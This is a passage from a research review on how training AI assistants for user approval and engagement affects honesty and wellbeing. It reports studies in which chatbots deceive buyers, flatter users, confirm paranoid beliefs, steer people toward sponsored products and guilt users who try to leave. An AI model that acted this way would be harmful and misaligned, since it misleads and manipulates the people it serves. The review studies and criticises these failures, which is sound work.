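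The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the trained model to reason before answering, which it had not done during training, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Winning over buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the models had more opportunity to win honestly. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message, an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In the training method shown below, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

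GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had given no advantage.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
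| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary gives these changes in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. For example, it gives the rise in disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent as a 188.6 per cent increase. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 per cent increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

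False claims can explain only part of the gains. The win rate of Llama's sales pitches rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share that were misleading rose by about 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. By the same calculation, false claims account for at most two fifths of Qwen's gain on social media. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

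So the models seem to have won mostly by writing messages that the audience liked better. But a message can mislead without containing a false statement that GPT-4o would catch. The share of campaign messages that were populist also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. The models had been instructed to stay truthful, so even a small increase in false claims shows that training on approval can make models break an explicit rule more often.

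Simulated buyers predicted real people's choices well in the one case that El and Zou checked. Real people compared the trained and untrained Llama's pitches 925 times and chose the trained model's 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly the simulated figure. But they judged the pitches without receiving the product or finding out whether its description was true.

### Rating advice after the purchase

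In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people rated a shopping chatbot before and after they learned what they had bought. The chatbot had information on the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need an 8K television when none of the three was 8K.

The researchers trained chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then trained another version with *hindsight feedback*, in which a language model simulated what would happen after the purchase and the customer saw this before rating the chatbot. This chatbot said that none of the televisions was suitable.

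In a test of the two chatbots with 200 people, a purchase scored 1 if it met the customer's need at the lowest price and −1 if it was useless. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
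| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so in this case misleading real customers brought hardly any extra approval. But a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, because they did not show the harm of misleading people.

Hindsight removes the advantage of a false promise because the customer learns it was false before giving a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as nothing the chatbot says to the customer can change it. But many consequences, such as those of medical or career advice, are harder to simulate than those of buying a television without 8K. Participants were also learning the outcome of a purchase they had made only for a study.

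Later ratings also don't help with someone like Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, who has already become a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges the videos.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers retrain their models many times, often partly on text that earlier versions wrote. If each round strengthened a bad habit, even slight sycophancy could become extreme. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a trait, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then repeatedly training a new version on the previous one's output.

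When the new versions only learned to imitate this output, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In the tests that used documents instead of conversations, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes in the amount of data often made the growth disappear. Models in which a trait did grow also tended to become incoherent. For example, one that had become extremely optimistic wrote mostly lucky emojis.

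Training on preferences gave a different result. The trait reliably grew when each round continued from the last version and treated the newer model's answers as the preferred ones, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. The researchers built in the assumption that users always prefer the newer answers, and they didn't test sycophancy in this part of the study. Still, Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot by continuing from the last version, as a developer would to keep a deployed model up to date with its users' feedback.

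Restarting training from the original model should therefore make a habit such as flattery build up more slowly. But if users still gave flattery higher ratings, each new model could learn it again from them.

### What users know

Dropping user feedback altogether would also discard information that helps models improve their answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. They asked two models to improve the answer, with or without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases when it saw the objection and 70 per cent when it did not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent.

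A model predictably does better when someone points out its mistake. The more useful finding is that an AI judge, which developers often use in place of people, often failed to choose the corrected answer. The researchers took cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong model which version was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

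Another model had classified the answers as fixed or not, and on real conversations its classifications agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. They agreed well in a second test, where the researchers had planted the errors, such as a command that deleted every account, not just the inactive ones. In that test the judge chose the corrected answer 55 per cent of the time for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller one. So AI judges can miss errors that users notice, but the size of the gap on real conversations is uncertain.

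These users wrote down what was wrong, whereas Williams and colleagues' chatbot received only a score. If a user complains that a command deletes the wrong accounts, a developer can check the complaint and use it to correct the answer without rewarding whatever pleased the user. But a developer can't tell from a thumbs up whether a booking actually happened.

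## Experiments with people: persuasion and flattery by AI

Most of those training experiments used simulated users, and real people may be harder to persuade or mislead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how far a conversation with a language model changes people's minds. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about political issues, drawn from a set of 707 that was balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them of it.

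The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the position the model argued for than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further in conversation than with a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52 per cent further.

### What makes a model persuasive

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions separately.

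| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

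The result in the first row is less certain for commercial models, whose size had no reliable link with persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them presumably comes from OpenAI's later training.

The reward model is the closest example here of an optimiser rewarded for changing people. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That matched the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024, so choosing replies for their persuasiveness doesn't require the resources of a leading developer.

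The more persuasive models mostly made more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But instructing the models to use facts also made them less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made 22 claims per conversation and got 30 per cent of them wrong, or six or seven claims. Across the experiments, it made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation and got 16 per cent wrong, or about one claim.

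The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce claims quickly may run short of true ones. If so, models that know more should have less trouble being both persuasive and accurate, although GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, got more than 30 per cent of its claims wrong in one experiment.

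### Does personal data help?

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), by Francesco Salvi and three co-authors, found a much larger benefit from personal data. In the experiment, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received personal information about them. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 82 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human. Without the information, the increase was 21 per cent, which could easily be chance.

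The two studies use different scales. If someone has an even chance of moving towards a human opponent's view, an 82 per cent increase in the odds raises that chance to about 65 per cent, but it doesn't show how far the person moves. The debate study was also small, with 150 debates in each condition. By a rough calculation from its results, personal data increased GPT-4's odds by 50 per cent, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost no increase to more than a doubling of the odds.

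Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could also explain their views during the conversation. The chatbots may have learned most of what they needed from these replies, so that a profile added little. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes another experiment in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than a single generic message. The finding on chats conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' result.

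The evidence suggests that personal data add little to an AI's persuasiveness in a single political conversation. They might add more if the assistant had a record of which arguments had worked on someone over months of conversation, but neither Salvi's nor Hackenburg's experiments gave the model such a record. Personal data can also help a model select whom to mislead, as in Williams and colleagues' training experiment.

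### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. AI models moved people's opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for professional door-to-door fundraisers.

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against the AI.

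People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the approval formula, this corresponds to a very low chance of catching an error, which is when presentation raises approval more than honest work does. But unlike someone spending their own money, these participants had no particular reason to check what they read.

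Changing a person's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

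Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The chatbot seems to have led those supporters to act on a view they already held, without changing what they wanted.

### How long the effects last

Costello, Pennycook and Rand used persuasion to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they tested whether evidence tailored to a person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory could weaken that belief. According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 American believers talked to GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in the theory they had chosen fell by 20 per cent on average. Costello and colleagues also found that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell.

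In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) followed up on conversations about immigration. The table compares how much of each effect remained.

| Conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
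| GPT-4 Turbo on conspiracy theories | 2 months | About all of it |
| Newer models on political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from the study with the debaters, where the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect that lost 60 per cent of its strength every month would be almost gone after ten months, so political persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly.

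The conspiracy result may have lasted because people who have seen strong evidence against a claim have little reason to return to it, whereas they keep hearing both sides of a political argument. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in their models and measures. If it is right, accurate persuasion would keep more of its value than inaccurate persuasion.

Fading doesn't matter when the goal is a single vote or sale. A lasting change would require repeating the conversation, which is expensive for a campaign but not for an assistant that people open every day. These experiments measured only brief encounters, so they can't show whether the effects of daily conversations would accumulate or whether people would grow used to them.

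### The cost of getting people to listen

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot and with campaign advertisements. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Both raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect was about 5 points after five weeks.

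Outside a survey, a campaign must first get people's attention. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 payment. They also worked out the cost of conversations on Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
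| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep 1 per cent of their survey effect in real life, because people ignore them, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 1 per cent was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. The median was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of persuading someone with advertisements to about $7. Advertisements would be cheaper than every chatbot method in the table if they kept just over 2 per cent of their survey effect.

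Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation. For the unpaid users from Meta, the other $3.63 went toward finding someone willing to talk. Even with the $1 payment, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the advertisement exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore thought chatbots were hard to use on a large scale, however persuasive they were. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general.

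Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text 1.1 million people, and thousands replied. The candidate won easily, so it is hard to tell from the result whether the assistant helped.

Newer models may also be more persuasive than the two that Chen and colleagues tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares more recent models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to such advertisements.

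The developer of a popular assistant doesn't have to find an audience, so it has already paid most of the cost of persuasion in the table. If its users responded like the people in the surveys, a 5-cent conversation with a 5-point effect would cost $1 per person persuaded. The real cost is probably higher, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may not sit through an argument about immigration.

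Human persuaders are far more expensive than AI. The fundraisers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23. They raised donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence per person, out of a possible £1, while the AI raised them by 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect when people made a new donation decision four and a half months later.

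None of these figures measures the cost of meeting people's preferences instead of changing them. A campaign could also win votes by adopting a policy that voters prefer, but the experiments held the policies fixed.

### What flattery does to the person flattered

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 AI models and people endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

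The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint by Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and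 the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in the third experiment and in one of the first two.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

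People also trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced both groups equally.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery because the other model openly disapproved. Some of the gap could come from people who became more apologetic after an AI told them they were wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so being less willing to apologise was sometimes the right response. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model for comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

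For a system trained on ratings, the last two rows of the table matter most. Agreeing with the user takes no extra computation and earns a higher rating. It also leaves the user more convinced that they were right, but training on the immediate rating rewards the model only for the pleasant answer, so the change in belief is a side effect. If more confident users then rated agreement even higher, there would also be an influence incentive, but that can't be tested in a single conversation.

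Longer horizons can discourage clickbait, but they probably wouldn't correct flattery. People expected to return more often to the sycophantic model, so a developer who replaced ratings with return visits might still reward flattery. Ratings given after the event would also help less than they did with Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, because someone who never apologises may not learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

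The experiments do not test a third kind of assistant, one that tells users they were wrong but helps them so well that they are glad of it. So the experiments can't show whether a model could earn the same ratings by giving better advice.

### Sponsored answers

Companies can also use a chatbot's influence to sell things. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes an early experiment with advertisements in a chatbot's answers. When GPT-4o included sponsored content, 13 per cent more participants said it had influenced them.

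In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so these were no better than the others on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

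In the last column of the table, people who noticed no steering score zero. Everyone else's score is the fraction of the books they named that were actually sponsored.

| How the participant shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
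| Chatbot that promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Arguing for a book more than doubled its chances of being chosen, while putting it first made little difference. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. The chatbot costs roughly the same to run whether it describes books neutrally or promotes them, so a seller could switch 34 in every 100 customers to a sponsored book just by changing the instructions. By comparison, even a large increase in television advertising for an established brand rarely changes sales by more than a few per cent.

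But most participants didn't care much which book they got. When offered a dollar instead, between 61 and 70 per cent took it. People are easily swayed between things they value about equally, and the same pitch might have much less effect on their choice of a car or a mortgage.

People who had talked to a promoting chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had aroused real interest, but it could also mean that one unfamiliar thriller is about as good as another. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with promoting chatbots and by only 1 point among those who had used the search page. In the chatbot groups, roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep their book changed their minds, some perhaps out of annoyance.

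A sponsored product can also be worse for the buyer. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, after the operator had gently steered them towards it. In the paper's own test of twelve models, a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations. A table puts the prices next to each other, so the buyer no longer depends on the model's choice of what to mention. But few people will think to ask for one if they haven't noticed any steering.

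### Purchases without a change of taste

The book experiment changed what people bought, perhaps only by changing what they believed about a particular book. Participants who had used a chatbot rated themselves no more likely to read their book within a month than those who had used the search page. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later bought more books of the same kind.

Researchers have hardly tested whether talking to an AI can change people's tastes. The political experiments measured opinions about policies, which depend on beliefs as well as values, and the chatbots changed those opinions mainly by making factual claims. The closest evidence is that people who had talked to a sycophantic model said they wanted to use it again. But this was a stated intention after a single conversation, and the model may have appealed to tastes they already had.

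A proper test would take weeks, as the yoghurt experiment did. One group of readers could use an assistant that keeps recommending historical novels, and another group could use one that follows their stated interests. After two months, everyone would get money to spend in a plain catalogue with no assistant. If the first group bought more historical novels, the researchers would still have to rule out that they had only come to believe the genre was better written. They could ask both groups to rate short passages from historical novels without seeing titles or authors. Readers whose taste had changed should enjoy the passages more even when nobody recommends them.

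## Usage data: how people respond to deployed AI assistants

Outside experiments, people choose what to ask an assistant, and many keep using it for months. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of what raters prefer.

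### Grading 1.5 million conversations

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not really his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they graded each conversation on its potential to have these effects, from none to severe. Suppose a user with common symptoms fears that he has a rare disease. The grade is none if Claude says that many conditions cause such symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and severe if it confirms his diagnosis without caveats.

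A small Claude model first discarded conversations where the question rarely comes up, such as most coding, and those where the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
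| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are therefore rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day in the top right cell. At least moderate potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

More than 95 per cent of Opus's grades were within one level of a human grader's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if Opus wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe for distorted beliefs, half of the severe cases in that row would be mistakes.

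The researchers also looked for signs of an actual effect, such as a user saying he regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. They consider these rates lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

Users had usually asked for the responses they got. Where beliefs were at risk, Claude seldom invented facts but more often agreed too readily, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" when a user claimed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were spying on him. Most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation. Where actions were at risk, people asked "what should I do?" and accepted complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives. An answer like "CONFIRMED" gives the user the reassurance he wanted and may also change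 what he believes.

### What a thumbs up can miss

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded about 500,000 more that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and across topics.

When there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, the share of thumbs up fell below average. This looks like the effect of hindsight in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, but it arises partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average. Most of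 them kept those beliefs, so asking them for a later rating would probably not have helped.

A developer therefore can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to find these conversations, and training directly on the ratings could make such conversations more common. But the ratings don't show that users preferred the risky answers to better ones, because nobody saw two answers to the same message. Suppose people who describe a painful break-up give a thumbs up 85 per cent of the time, whatever the chatbot says, and everyone else does so 75 per cent of the time. Risky conversations would score above average even if a more careful answer would have pleased the same people as much. Comparing conversations on the same broad topic only partly solves this problem.

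In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers higher than disapproving ones, which provides part of the missing comparison. On Claude, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating also covers the whole conversation, and people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't.

User ratings usually shape a chatbot through a reward model, which need not favour the same answers as users do. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select from these answers. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so this reward model pushed the chatbot neither towards such answers nor away from them. The result is rough because the AI grader sometimes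 treated nearly identical answers differently.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, and the new models may have contributed. But the increase took months, and according to Anthropic, sycophancy had been declining from one generation of models to the next. The people giving feedback may also have changed. As models get better at coding, for instance, fewer users have a reason to complain about broken code, so emotional conversations make up more of the ratings.

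### A companion app tuned for longer conversations

Some developers have trained chatbots on users' behaviour instead of their ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The developers had further trained a small language model on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it dull.

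In the simplest version, the developers used past conversations, rather than paid raters, to train a reward model to predict whether the user would reply to a message. The chatbot wrote four messages each time and sent the one with the highest score. Another version predicted whether the user would leave the message alone or press a button for a different one, and a third predicted both.

Chai tested the three versions for 30 days on separate groups of new users. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of users active on day 30.

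| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different message | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Some of the extra conversation apparently gave people little reason to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes a similar pattern, in which viewers keep watching after they have had enough. Asking a chatbot for a different message is a small complaint, so a chatbot that avoids such complaints may be closer to giving people what they want.

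Retention is a poor guide to why people return, because it counts every returning user the same way. Some may enjoy better stories, which would be serving their preferences. Others may have formed a habit, which would be reshaping those preferences. Others may come back although they had planned to stop.

The pattern over time doesn't show whether users' preferences changed either. In Chai's test, the advantage in retention grew throughout the month, which could happen if a habit were forming but also if daily loss rates stayed constant. If the plain chatbot loses 5 per cent of its remaining users every day and the tuned one 4.2 per cent, the tuned chatbot has about 1 per cent more users after a day and 29 per cent more after 30 days, even if nobody's preferences change.

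Each reward model covered only the next one or two messages, but choosing between versions by 30-day retention could still have favoured one that happened to make people more attached to the app.

### When the user says goodbye

An app can also keep users longer by making it awkward to leave, without improving the conversation or building a habit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

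On average, five of the apps answered 37.4 per cent of goodbyes with an attempt to keep the user from leaving, such as a guilt-inducing message, a teasing hint or a reply that ignored the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this. The researchers don't know whether the behaviour came from training, from the developers' instructions or from the characters themselves. Chai's rate was the lowest of the five even though its developers had published a method for raising retention, so tuning a chatbot to bring people back need not make it try to stop them from leaving.

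To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, which used a blander version of the neutral reply, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column gives these ratings.

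| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

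People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint of something unsaid made them curious, and the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to write back. Many others were being polite. In a sample of those who sent at least one more message, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

This keeps users engaged without serving them. It relies on curiosity and manners that people already have, so it doesn't need to change them lastingly, and it takes the app only a sentence. The forceful replies may drive users away later, but the hint, which held people longest, had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. In a further experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

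The hint added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9 per cent. But in two of the three sets of real conversations that the researchers checked, only about 12 per cent contained a goodbye. If the other conversations ended silently, using the hint at every goodbye would add roughly 1 per cent to total use. None of the experiments followed people for long enough to show whether the effect fades.

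### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

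The engaging voice led people to talk to the chatbot for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those with text.

This second comparison is less reliable than random assignment suggests, because the voice also affected how long people talked, so matching people by minutes compares different kinds of people. For example, someone who spends five minutes a day on the text version is keener than the average user, while someone who spends five minutes a day with the engaging voice is less keen.

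Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. For example, a participant whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

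Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The trial shows that a company can increase use by changing the chatbot's voice, but it doesn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonely or dependent.

### Lonely people and their companions

Self-selection is a worse problem with companion chatbots, because loneliness is a reason to want one. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026.

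Only 11.8 per cent of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from the chatbot and to confide in it. Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used the app intensively or told it personal things. Across all users, though, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing.

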